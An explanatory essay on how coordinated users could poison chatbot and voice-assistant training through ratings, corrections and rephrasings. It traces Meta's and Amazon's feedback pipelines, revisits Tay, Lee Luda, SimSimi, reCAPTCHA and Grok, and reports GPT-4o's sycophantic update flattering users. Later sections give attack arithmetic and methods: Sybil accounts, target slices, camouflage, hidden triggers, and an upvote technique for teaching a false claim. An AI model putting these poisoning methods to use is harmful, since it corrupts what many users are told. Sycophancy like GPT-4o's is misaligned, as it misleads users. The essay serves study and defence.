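# Coordinated malicious user input as a source of training labels for chatbots and voice assistants

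## How users' words and ratings become training labels

Developers update chatbots such as ChatGPT and voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa after release by training them on some of what users type, say, rate and report. A *label* is anything in that data used as a signal of what was right or wrong, whether a rating, a correction, a report, or a piece of text treated as an example to imitate. The *label source* is the user or account the label came from.

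Amazon's engineers turned to users for training labels because annotating requests by hand had become too slow and expensive at Alexa's scale, according to *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2020). Meta's reason was that paid annotators who follow written guidelines may not share ordinary users' preferences, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

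Anyone with an account can supply labels, and some people will supply *malicious labels*, which are meant to make the trained system worse or to steer it. *Poisoning* means changing a trained system by putting chosen data or labels into its training set. One account among millions usually has little influence, so the main worry is a *coordinated group*, meaning several people or accounts that supply labels according to a shared plan.

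### The routes from input to label

Users' text can become a training label without being rated. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the words in stored text more probable, so including a text in the training set is enough to label it. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*, an early notice about training on Copilot conversations, gives the example of models picking up colloquial phrases and local references from users. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers read a subset of conversations and suggest better responses, which Google then uses to improve its models. In that case the reviewer's response is the label, so a coordinated group of users could influence the topics more easily than the answers.

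A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries much less information because it is a single verdict on a single reply, but it takes almost no effort to give. With "teach the bot" functions, a dissatisfied user types what the reply should have been, or what was wrong with it. If the developer trains the model to imitate the typed answer, that user has far more control than one who only gives a rating. Han and colleagues cite Meta's BlenderBot research chatbots as a precedent, in which optional written critiques helped correct poor replies.

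People seldom rate a voice assistant's responses, so its training labels come from their behaviour. Interrupting a response counts as negative feedback on it, and rephrasing a request suggests what the person meant the first time.

Companies can also use reports of bad content to train a separate safety filter that blocks it. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, for instance, allows the company to train its safeguards models on conversations flagged for safety review.

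### One reaction, from tap to changed weights

Han and colleagues describe one rating, the Love reaction, in enough detail to trace how it becomes a training label. Users of the Meta AI chatbot add this reaction, a heart, by pressing and holding a reply. The figures Han and colleagues report come from a live product.

When a user presses the heart, the system records up to ten turns of conversation history, the latest prompt, the reply, and a label of 1. A reply without a heart is labeled 0, so users who do nothing supply labels too. Only about one reply in a thousand receives a heart, so to have enough positive examples, Meta's engineers assembled a million records in which hearts made up 10%. This oversampling gives each heart, including any given in bad faith, roughly a hundred times the weight it has in ordinary traffic, relative to a reply without one.

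The records train a *reward model*, a model that learns from ratings to predict how good a reply is. Meta's was a fairly small language model (8 billion parameters), altered to output one number p, the estimated probability of a heart. For each record, training computes a loss

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is the 1 or 0 in the record, and adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller. Confident wrong predictions cost the most. The finished reward model can score replies that nobody has rated, which is how a hundred thousand hearts come to affect conversations everywhere.

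The chatbot itself changes in the next stage, *preference tuning*, which makes well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. Meta's chatbot, a model of 70 billion parameters, wrote four candidate replies to a prompt. The reward model scored them, and training moved the chatbot's weights towards the best one. A penalty kept the new version from drifting far from the old. Meta ran about 10,000 such steps and used two further reward models alongside the hearts, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both built on annotators' judgements. (Other developers skip the reward model and tune the chatbot directly on pairs of better- and worse-rated replies.)

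Meta then tested the resulting models on users, with at least a million prompts for each version. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 throughout. With a weight of 0.1 on Love reactions, the rate of those reactions rose by 9.7%. With a weight of 0.3, it rose by 28%, but the helpfulness score fell by about 16%.

The heavier weighting also made the bot say goodbye more often. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a chat, so replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. After tuning, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the bot said it at every turn. Nobody planned this, but a coordinated group would rely on the same mechanism. If ratings correlate with some feature of the replies, training can spread that feature to conversations the raters never saw.

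The reward model could also be used to test new versions before release. Across ten model versions, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the real change in hearts, and Han and colleagues recommend using it for this purpose alongside other checks. Malicious labels that distort the reward model would therefore also distort part of the release test.

Han and colleagues call user feedback "occasionally adversarial", but they kept adversarial examples in the training set. They had tried lightly filtering out ratings that punished proper refusals, found only marginal gains, and relied on the safety reward instead. The safety reward is a reasonable defense against hearts on dangerous replies, but it would do much less against hearts on a false claim that looks harmless. The heart model itself was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones.

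### Mistakes, shared tastes and malice

Ordinary labels contain many errors, such as when someone taps the wrong icon or rates a correct answer down because it was unwelcome. When these errors are independent, they largely cancel out as the number of ratings grows. Coordinated malicious labels don't cancel out, because they all err in the same direction, which the attackers choose.

In a hypothetical case, fifty honest users rate a good reply on an obscure topic, 45 voting it up and 5 mistakenly voting it down. Sixty accounts working together then vote it down, so the majority is now against it, 65 to 45. Yet sixty extra votes would barely change the error rate of a service with millions of ratings.

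Labels from honest users can also be biased. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data among the likely causes. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users in small-scale tests before the release had liked the new model, but OpenAI began a full rollback three days after finishing the rollout.

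OpenAI does not attribute the episode to malice. The episode shows that ordinary users' ratings can contribute to a visible change in a very large deployed chatbot. It also shows that a defender who sees thousands of labels leaning the same way needs more evidence before concluding that a group coordinated them.

### How Alexa turns rephrased requests into rewrites

Suppose Alexa hears "play maj and dragons" and answers that it can't find the artist. Some people give up, others ask for pop music, and some try again with "play imagine dragons". Ponnusamy and colleagues built a system that finds those successful second attempts and uses them to correct the same request for all users.

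The data were three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers. The system splits the logs into sessions, each a series of requests from one customer and device with no more than 45 seconds between one request and the next. It reduces each request to an interpretation, such as "music, play, album: Despicable Me", so that different wordings of the same request are treated alike. It marks a session as a failure if the user interrupted Alexa with "stop" or gave up after an error message, and marks every other session as a success.

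Put together, the sessions form an absorbing Markov chain: a network of states with a probability on each step between them, and two final states, success and failure, that no path leaves. The probabilities come from counting. If a quarter of the steps out of one interpretation lead to another, that step gets 0.25. For an original request s and a possible replacement t, the system computes

score(t) = P(success | t) × Σₙ Pₙ(t | s),

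where Pₙ(t | s) is the probability of being at t exactly n steps after s. If the best replacement scores higher than the chance that s succeeds as it stands, it becomes the rewrite. In the paper's small worked example, a request that never succeeded unaided scores two thirds with its rewrite.

A daily job stores the resulting pairs in a table. When any customer speaks, Alexa looks up the transcribed request there and, if it finds an entry, passes on the replacement without asking for confirmation.

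In a live comparison lasting more than two weeks, the rewrites cut the rate of defective interactions by more than 30%. Three months after release, the win/loss ratio was 11.8, meaning that 11.8 rewrites made the customer's experience significantly better for every one that made it significantly worse. The ratio counts each distinct rewrite once, regardless of how often customers encountered it.

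In one failure, the system rewrote "play carter five by lil wayne" as a request for *Carter Four*. Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that requests like this had often failed for a time, so users settled for something similar. Enough people did this to create a false equivalence between the two requests, although nobody gave a false label on purpose.

Pooling data across customers could therefore, in principle, let a coordinated group influence the system. Accounts that make a request, reject the response and then ask for something else look the same in the data as honest people rephrasing. Amazon's system required a minimum number of customers and interactions before it relied on a probability, and it blocked rewrites that did significantly worse than the original request. I expect both checks to protect common requests better than rare ones, which have few honest speakers to outnumber a group.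 When two rewrites conflicted, the system kept the most recent, which could favour a sudden burst of activity.

Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022) found in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* that the rewrites also contaminate the feedback used in later training. Suppose Alexa often mishears a request as "play theme", and the system rewrites it to "play team by lorde". Customers get their song and stop rephrasing. The logs then record "play theme" as a success, so the next round of training drops the rewrite, the failures return, and the cycle starts again. Treating every rewrite as the customer's own words causes the opposite error, because a bad rewrite, such as "play lady" for "play la da dee", then makes a valid request look defective.

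For each rewrite, the 2022 model estimates the probability that rewritten requests do better than the same requests left alone, and weights the rewrite accordingly. In almost six weeks of live tests in six languages, it reduced defects by 22.73% to 31.22% compared with the earlier model. But if a widespread rewrite with a long record of success suddenly starts to fail, it may take an equally large volume of negative feedback to outweigh that record. This weakness affects recovery from an attack as much as from an accident. To limit the harm in the meantime, Amazon relied on separate checks that were refreshed more often than the model.

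### Session manipulation, altered lookups and poisoning

A bot can produce something outrageous without having learned anything. In session manipulation, a user words a prompt so that the bot misbehaves in that conversation, but its weights don't change. Tay, the chatbot that Microsoft withdrew from Twitter in 2016, made some of its abusive posts this way, after users told it to repeat their words.

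Lookup corruption changes text that the bot consults when it answers, such as a web page, a company document or a stored memory about the user. It lasts as long as the altered text does and affects anyone whose conversations draw on that text. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* treats memory and model training as separate settings because memory personalises replies, while the training setting controls whether a conversation may be used to improve the models.

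Poisoning changes what training produces. It can affect people who never encounter the malicious text, and it persists until the developer retrains the system or restores an earlier version. Alexa looks up its rewrites in a table that users can't edit directly. A learning procedure computes the table from their behaviour, so false feedback there is also poisoning. The damage is easier to repair than in a language model because an engineer can delete one bad rewrite, whereas the effect of one thumbs-up on a language model isn't stored in any single weight.

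An investigator can narrow down the cause by repeating the prompt in a fresh session, from another account, with memory and search switched off. If the behaviour persists, the remaining possible causes are the model's weights and the instructions that the developer places before every conversation.

### What the large services say they train on

The table gives the consumer terms that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft had in place in late 2025 and 2026.

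| Service | Ordinary chats | Ratings and other feedback |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI may train on them by default on the Free, Plus and Pro plans; users can opt out | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down may bring the whole conversation into training, even after an opt-out |
| Gemini | Google uses them for training while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | With the setting off, feedback still brings in the last 24 hours of chats |
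| Claude | Anthropic trains on them if the user allows it | Anthropic stores the rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
| Meta AI | Meta adds interactions to its training data on a rolling basis | Labels in the training data may include human ratings |
| Copilot | Microsoft may train on them; users can opt out at any time | Microsoft's earlier notice named aggregated thumbs-up and thumbs-down choices as training material |

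Anthropic's terms date from August 2025, when it asked consumer users to choose by 28 September whether to allow training, as MacRumors reported in *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train on questions people in the European Union asked Meta AI. In November 2025, the American fact-checking outlet PolitiFact reported that people who use Meta's chatbot could not opt out.

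By default, OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or API, and Anthropic does not train on data from its commercial products. Anthropic makes an exception for feedback that business customers send through the thumbs buttons, according to its business version of *Is my data used for model training?*

These terms all permit training on user input, but they don't establish that any particular rating was used. The opt-outs exist for privacy and offer little protection against poisoning, because someone who wants to influence training won't opt out.

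Some privacy measures may make defence harder. Anthropic unlinks feedback from the user's identity before using it, and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the account. A defender who wants to judge a rating by the user's history would have to do so before that separation, or keep some pseudonymous link.

According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, when a user switches training off, the company stops using that person's stored chats for future training, but the data stays in models it has already trained.

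## Documented campaigns, and what each one changed

As of October 2026, no one has publicly proven that coordinated ratings changed a large current chatbot. Groups of users have made chatbots post hateful remarks, attached abuse to schoolchildren's names and tried to corrupt the transcription of scanned books. They used typed text rather than thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and in the two most famous cases it is doubtful that the system learned anything from it.

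To judge what a campaign achieved, an investigator needs to know whether the users coordinated, how their input entered the system, whether the system learned from it or merely repeated it, and whether the effect lasted beyond the conversation. All the cases below come from real deployments. Outsiders have had to reconstruct them from screenshots, press reports and company statements, because the companies kept private the logs that could settle most of the disputes.

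### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. The bot wrote in the style of a 19-year-old American woman. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers had trained it on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, and expected it to learn more language from its conversations. Microsoft hoped to repeat the success of XiaoIce, its chatbot in China, which had held more than 40 million conversations without a major incident.

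Microsoft had prepared for some abuse. It later described filters, user studies and stress tests. Tay also gave safe, canned answers on a few sensitive subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police in 2014.

The most detailed timeline of the attack on Tay comes from a blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), whose author searched Twitter and the anonymous message board 4chan for traces of it. The first thread about Tay on /pol/, 4chan's politics board, began at 11:00 on the day of the launch. According to IEEE Spectrum, a post on 4chan linked to Tay's account and encouraged people to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. For almost six hours, users provoked the bot more or less at random, with no sign that they knew how it worked. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes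 later, someone posted instructions on /pol/, with an example showing that it worked.

Microsoft suspended Tay's account 16 hours after launch. By then Tay had tweeted about 96,000 times, an average of 100 tweets a minute. Nobody has published a count of how many of those tweets were offensive, or how many the 4chan users had prompted. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) reports that Microsoft's staff spent hours deleting the worst tweets, including a call for genocide.

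Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" that exploited a vulnerability. Peter Lee, the vice president in charge of its research division, admitted to a "critical oversight" but, as PCWorld noted at the time, didn't explain how the attack worked. The company has never publicly explained the flaw.

The coordination is well documented, though it was loose. 4chan requires no membership or real names, so anyone who read the thread could join in. Participants needed only a common target and a trick that worked.

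### How much Tay learned

Tay did damage even when it only repeated a user's words, because it replied in public and one user could make it show an obscene sentence to thousands of people. Game developer Zoë Quinn, a frequent target of online abuse, posted a screenshot of Tay insulting her at another user's prompting.

Screenshots are poor evidence that a chatbot has learned from users. Participants shared Tay's replies as retweets or screenshots, and a screenshot that leaves out the "repeat after me" makes a repeated sentence look like the bot's own. The blogger suspected that press reports of unprompted abuse relied on such screenshots instead of the original threads.

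In the first version of his post, the blogger claimed that repeated phrases entered Tay's language system and became available for later conversations. He then searched for examples, found none in which Tay reused the planted text without the command, and withdrew the claim. PCWorld reported that many people believed Tay learned the phrases it repeated, but they seem to have based this on assumptions about how such a bot worked. The blogger's search is some evidence against this belief, although he couldn't see Tay's code and could have checked only a small part of 96,000 tweets.

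The main evidence that Tay did learn from trolls is its answer to a question about whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The blogger found the original thread in Google's cache and confirmed that nobody had told Tay to repeat this. IEEE Spectrum treats the reply as proof that Tay had internalised the trolls' language. The blogger thought it looked like an ordinary failure of a program that assembles sentences from a large body of text, because it joins Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism in a way that makes no sense.

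His reading seems at least as likely. Microsoft had trained Tay on a great deal of public text before anyone on 4chan heard of it, and that text could easily have contained all three subjects. To prove that Tay learned the association from the attackers, someone would have to show that it appeared in their messages first and that Tay didn't produce it before they arrived. Nobody outside Microsoft could make that comparison.

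Tay's tweets about Gamergate, an online campaign of harassment directed largely at women in the games industry, are just as hard to interpret. Some users persistently tried to teach Tay to support Gamergate, and at one point the bot answered a user with "i think i do". Later it sent different people almost identical replies condemning the campaign. The Washington Post took these as a sign that Microsoft's staff had stepped in. If so, the later replies are evidence of the staff's intervention and can't be used to judge what the users had achieved. Tay also gave two contradictory opinions of Caitlyn Jenner, the former athlete and television personality, which would be surprising if a group had taught it a settled view.

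A commenter on the blog, who claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay, described it as a search engine with no AI in it. Even if that is true, a bot that retrieves stored sentences can still learn from users when the developer adds their messages to the store.

On the available evidence, Tay was probably just repeating users in most of its worst posts, and lasting learning is possible but unproven. On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. It posted jokes about drugs, then got stuck tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Microsoft had taken the bot down to make adjustments, so these later posts can't show what it had kept from its first release.

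A much smaller bot provides a clearer, though anecdotal, example of learning. The blog quotes a developer who wrote on the forum Hacker News that their chatbot had turned racist a day or two after they activated it. The developer used the logs to trace the change to one especially hostile user. They left the bot running, and months later it still occasionally made racist remarks, though less often. No group was involved, but the developer could connect the later replies to the person who had supplied the language, which nobody has publicly done for Tay.

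### Lee Luda

Many people saw the chatbot Lee Luda as a second Tay. The South Korean start-up Scatter Lab launched it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old female student, and it attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month. Luda called lesbians disgusting, made similar remarks about black people, and took part in sexual conversations that users posted online. Scatter Lab suspended the service on 11 January 2021, twenty days after its official launch.

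There are conflicting accounts of the cause. According to The Diplomat's *Chatbot Gone Awry Starts Conversations About AI Ethics in South Korea* (2021), groups in certain online communities were training Luda to respond to sexual commands, and users were also training it to produce hate speech. Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, denied that Luda was a repeat of Tay. He wrote that Luda did not immediately apply users' conversations to its learning system (The Korea Herald, *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time*, 2021).

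Users certainly exchanged methods. Several message boards carried posts with screenshots and titles such as "How to make Luda a sex slave". The best record of what people did is *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, by Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022). They collected posts from DC Inside's Luda section, on a Korean site similar to Reddit, between 1 and 8 January 2021, and kept 639 that showed a usable dialogue. Three researchers then classified each post by its content and by what the user seemed to be trying to find out.

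About 23% of the dialogues were hostile, meaning they contained hate speech, contentious social issues, sexual perversion or harassment, and about 42% were friendly or romantic. In 49% of the dialogues, the user wasn't testing Luda at all. Another 18% were technical tests, such as sending the same sentence repeatedly or checking whether Luda remembered earlier messages. The researchers classed 10% as treating the bot as a dating simulation or "taming" it into submission, and 8% as testing its reaction to hate speech or sexual harassment.

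These shares describe what people chose to show off on one site, so they can't be applied to all 750,000 users. Cho and colleagues also chose dates before what they call the influx of trolls, so the hostile share may have risen afterwards. The classification was also uncertain, since the researchers' agreement about users' purposes was 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Anyone who hopes to sort malicious users from curious ones by reading their messages may have the same difficulty, because three trained people often disagreed even with both the dialogue and the user's own title for it.

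Some users found innocent-looking phrases that got past Luda's safety system and drew sexual replies. This is session manipulation, and a forum makes it more effective because everyone can reuse wording that worked for one person.

The hateful replies came instead from the data Scatter Lab used to build Luda. South Korea's privacy regulator found that the company had trained Luda's algorithms on about 9.4 billion messages from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. The company had collected them through two of its other apps, one of which analysed couples' chats to measure their affection. It programmed Luda to answer by selecting a message from a separate database of 100 million written by women in their twenties, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*.

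If Luda selected its replies from that database, a real woman had probably typed the remark about lesbians in a private chat before the bot existed. Users could choose the subject and press for a reaction, but they hadn't written the reply. Two observations support this. Cho and colleagues found dialogues in which Luda raised a controversial subject first, which astonished users who hadn't been testing it, though the researchers don't report how many such dialogues they found. Luda also gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers, which are far more likely to have come from old private messages than from users teaching it.

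Kim had an interest in denying that users had corrupted his product, but the regulator's finding makes his account more credible. He planned to apply the first results of training on hostile conversations within the first quarter of 2021, but Luda was probably suspended before that happened. The Diplomat mentions a personalisation feature that let users train the bot, and this feature may have changed how Luda treated an individual user. There is no public evidence that one user's hostile messages changed its replies to others.

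Scatter Lab decided to discard the database and the conversation model once the official investigations ended, Koo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. The regulator fined the company 103.3 million won, about $93,000, in April 2021. A Seoul court ruled on a class action in June 2025, and the case is under appeal, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The fine and the lawsuit both concern the use of people's private messages. The hateful replies most likely came from those messages too, so screening user feedback would not have prevented them.

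### SimSimi

It is much clearer that SimSimi, a South Korean chatbot dating from 2002, learned from its users. Its "teach" function lets any user enter a piece of text and the reply SimSimi should give when someone else types it, so the user supplies both the input and its label. *The digital playground bully* (The City, 2017) quotes the app's own description of its replies as "totally taught by users".

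In early 2012 SimSimi became popular in Thailand and began to swear in Thai and insult politicians by name. The culture minister said the government had asked the developer to remove rude comments, according to The Nation's *Libel warning over sharp-tongued chat robot*. PRI (2012) reported that the developer agreed to take a list of Thai curse words and erase them. Such a list can remove swearing but would miss a false accusation in polite language. Later accounts, including BBC's *Anti-bullying campaigners call for a ban on chatbot app SimSimi*, describe a ban in Thailand, but these reports from the time describe only requests for removal.

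Five years later, pupils in Ireland used the same function against one another. Someone would teach SimSimi an abusive reply to a classmate's name, and anyone who then typed the name would see it. The Journal's *What is SimSimi* (2017) explains that a small group could attach a range of abuse to one person. At the time, the app was the most downloaded in the country, according to The Irish Times' *SimSimi app linked to bullying suspends access to Irish users*.

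The abuse stayed in the app after the pupil who entered it had finished the conversation. One mother found vile comments under the name of her teenage daughter, who had never installed the app. SimSimi told her to wait 15 days for action on her complaint. Users could delete a limited number of taught replies themselves, after which each deletion cost a dollar. At the end of March 2017, after complaints from parents and schools and a petition with 5,000 signatures, the developer suspended the service in Ireland. SimSimi then answered every message there with "I do not talk in Ireland for a while".

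Coordination is plausible here but undocumented, since no report identifies a particular group of pupils or a shared plan. The function hardly required coordination. A schoolchild's name is an easy *target slice* (the narrow set of topics or prompts that an attack aims at) because few other people will teach the bot a reply to it.

The effect is unusually easy to see in SimSimi because the bot can repeat a stored reply word for word. The developer can also delete that reply, as Amazon's engineers can delete a bad Alexa rewrite. Today's large chatbots don't publish one user's correction to everyone in this way. SimSimi therefore shows how badly an unfiltered "teach the bot" function can fail, but it is little help in estimating how many malicious labels would change the behavior of a model trained on millions.

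### The false word in reCAPTCHA

In 2009, 4chan users tried to corrupt the training labels of a non-conversational system that combined several people's answers. They wanted the site's founder, known as moot, to win *Time* magazine's online poll of the world's most influential people, but reCAPTCHA blocked automated voting. reCAPTCHA asked visitors to type distorted words to prove they were human, and used their answers to transcribe scanned books and newspapers that character-recognition software couldn't read.

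Each reCAPTCHA test showed a control word, which the system already knew and used to check the visitor, and a word that the software had failed to read with confidence. The visitor's answer to the second word became a label. After failing to write a program that could read the images, the 4chan users tried to exploit this design by flooding reCAPTCHA with the word "penis" as the answer to unknown words. If the system had come to accept that answer often enough, automated voting would have become easier. Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009) describes the attempt as a failure, though moot won the poll by other means.

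The control word gave limited protection, because someone who could tell the two words apart could type the control word correctly and lie about the other. This is a very simple form of *camouflage*, in which an attacker labels most items honestly so that the system trusts their account on the few they want to corrupt.

Repetition was the stronger defence. Google Books' engineering director, Jimi Crawford, told Fox News that the system showed uncertain words to a number of people. In the published design, each person's answer counted as one vote and each software guess as half a vote, and an answer needed at least 2.5 votes to be accepted. Three people typing the same false word could therefore get it accepted, but only if the system happened to show all three the same image.

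If a campaign supplies 1% of all answers and the system assigns words at random, the chance that the first three people to see a given word all belong to the campaign is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. At 10%, it is one in a thousand. The attackers could choose their answer but not the words they labelled, so they could not concentrate their votes. Chatbot users who rate replies are in a stronger position because they write their own prompts, so a group can direct all its ratings at one subject.

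### Voice assistants and Wikipedia

Voice assistants have read out false statements that users planted in Wikipedia, even though the assistants had not been trained on them. In April 2017 a Burger King television advertisement ended with an actor asking, "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" The question was meant to make viewers' Google Home speakers read out the start of the Wikipedia article on the hamburger. People quickly edited the article to add false ingredients, including cyanide, and some speakers read those out. Within hours, Google stopped its speakers from responding to the advertisement.

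This was lookup corruption, so the false ingredient would disappear from new answers once Wikipedia's editors reversed the change and Google updated its copy. Several people made the edits with the same joke in mind, but there is no good evidence that they planned them together. Burger King had arranged for the speakers to consult the article in order to advertise a hamburger.

### Grok and the missing cases of coordinated ratings

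The most prominent recent candidate is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI operates on the social network X. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks in public replies. Musk said that it had been too compliant with users' prompts and too easy to manipulate. xAI said that a change to code outside the underlying language model had made Grok draw on the tone and content of X users' posts, including extremist ones, for about 16 hours.

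Users baited Grok, and their posts shaped its replies. But according to xAI, its own code had made the bot imitate them, and the behaviour stopped without retraining when xAI removed that code. Outsiders can't fully check this explanation, but no public evidence shows that a group changed Grok's weights by supplying false labels.

The sycophantic GPT-4o update did involve users' ratings, but OpenAI did not blame a coordinated group for it.

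The lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded. The people who attacked Tay wanted an audience and posted their results, so outsiders can reconstruct the campaign down to the minute. A group that votes down accurate replies on an obscure subject would have no such clear results to post. Its members can't see the reward model or the other ratings, and months may pass before a new version of the chatbot appears, with many unrelated changes. The developer would be best placed to notice the attack but would have little reason to announce it. For the same reasons, there is no basis for claiming that such attacks are common.

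| Case | Did users coordinate? | Route | Did the system learn? | Did the effect outlast the conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Yes, through a public 4chan thread | Tweets to the bot, many with "repeat after me" | Mostly repetition; learning is unproven | Its tweets remained until Microsoft deleted them; no lasting change in the bot is proven |
| Lee Luda, 2020–21 | Users shared methods on forums; no single plan is known | Chat messages | Probably not from users; the hateful replies most likely came from stored private messages | No evidence that it did |
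| SimSimi, 2012 and 2017 | Plausible among pupils, but undocumented | The "teach" function | Yes, it stored the taught replies | Yes, until someone removed the replies |
| reCAPTCHA, 2009 | Yes, among 4chan users | False transcriptions of unknown words | The attack reportedly failed | No known effect |
| Google Home and Wikipedia, 2017 | No good evidence of a shared plan | Edits to a Wikipedia article | No, it read the text aloud | Yes, while the altered text remained available |
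| Grok, 2025 | Users baited it; no shared plan is proven | Posts on X that the bot read when replying | No, according to xAI | It ended when xAI removed the faulty code |

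## How many malicious labels a group can supply, and how many suffice

Nobody has publicly proven that coordinated ratings changed a large chatbot, so estimates of how many malicious labels it would take come from laboratory experiments in which researchers poison a dataset, train a model on it and measure what changed. Some of the evidence on how attacks scale is mathematical. The amounts needed in the experiments range from about a hundred false labels to a quarter of the dataset, largely because the simulated attackers had different goals and powers.

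### Writing down the threat model

A threat model states what the attackers want, what each of their accounts controls, and how many of their labels reach training. Without one, a claim that a chatbot can withstand 1% malicious labels could mean 1% of all ratings or 1% of the ratings on one subject.

Some attackers want to make the chatbot's replies worse on every subject. Others want it to repeat one false claim. An attacker may also plant a hidden trigger, a word or phrase that makes the model misbehave whenever it appears in a prompt. Researchers call this a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

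A defender can test for a false claim by asking ordinary questions about the topic. For hidden triggers, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, measure the attack success rate,

ASR = P(π(T(x)) ∈ B),

where x is a random test prompt, T(x) is the same prompt with the trigger added, π(T(x)) is the finished chatbot's reply, and B is the set of forbidden replies. A tester who doesn't know the trigger can't measure this rate, so a poisoned model can pass ordinary tests.

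What an account controls depends on the product. A SimSimi user wrote both the prompt and the reply. A chatbot user who presses thumbs-up chooses the prompt and the rating, but the model writes the reply, so the user can only reward something the model has said. The reCAPTCHA attackers typed their own answers but couldn't choose which words they saw. Paid annotators can be attackers too. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, assume an annotator who writes harmful prompts, sees two replies to each, and marks the more harmful one as better.

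The threat model should also record what the attackers know. Someone who can inspect the model, or a close copy of it, may be able to work out which false labels will do the most harm.

The number of malicious labels that reach training is roughly the number of accounts, times the labels each one gives, times the fraction left after filtering and sampling. There may be far fewer people than accounts, because one person or organisation can run many *Sybil accounts*, which pose as separate users.

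### Three hundred people and one topic

Suppose a chatbot service receives 100,000 honest ratings a week, of which 200 concern the safety of one town's drinking water. Three hundred people agree to make the chatbot call the water unsafe. They can write prompts and rate replies, and each gives ten ratings on this topic in a week.

The group's 3,000 ratings are 2.9% of all 103,000 ratings but 94% of the 3,200 ratings on the town's water. The obvious response is to cap the number of ratings each account can give on a topic.

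| Ratings per account | Group's ratings | Share of all ratings | Share of the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 2.9% | 94% |
| 2 | 600 | 0.6% | 75% |
| 1 | 300 | 0.3% | 60% |

Even a cap of one rating per account leaves the group with a majority. Caps do increase the number of accounts needed to outvote the 200 honest ratings, though, from 21 at ten ratings each to 101 at two each.

The table assumes the cap removes no honest ratings. If the 200 honest ratings came from 40 residents who gave five each, a cap of two would cut those ratings to 80, and the group would supply 88% of the topic's ratings. Thirty people with ten Sybil accounts each could also do everything the 300 people do.

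Random sampling doesn't reduce the group's share either. If the service trains on one rating in ten, it will use about 300 of the group's ratings and 20 honest ones, so the group still supplies 94% of the ratings on the topic. Sampling does reduce the number of malicious labels, which may protect the chatbot if the attack needs a certain number of labels, but not if it needs a certain share.

### Teaching a false claim through upvotes

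In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated attacker almost the same powers as the people in this example. The attacker chooses the prompt and the rating, but the model writes the reply. A chatbot that knows the right answer will rarely give the false one on its own, which makes it hard for the attacker to get a false reply to upvote.

The attacker avoids this problem by asking the model to choose at random between a true answer and a false one, then upvoting the false answer when it appears. The simulated feedback also includes downvotes on true answers.

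The random choice works well because of how preference tuning measures change. Hillel and colleagues mainly used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For a reply y to a prompt x, it uses the quantity

r = log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π₀ is the probability that the original model gives the reply, and π is the probability after some training. An upvote pushes r up and a downvote pushes it down. If the original model gives the false answer half the time, its probability can double, so r can rise from 0 to log 2. If the original model always gives that answer when asked, r has no room to rise. If it almost never does, the attacker must ask many times before there is anything to upvote.

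Models were close to this balance in practice. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43% of trials, and Qwen 2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, gave it in about 47%. Zephyr-7B-beta, the model used for the main experiments, included it in 68% of its replies, sometimes with other text around it. If a model gives the false answer about half the time, an attacker would need roughly 400 requests to collect 200 upvotes for it.

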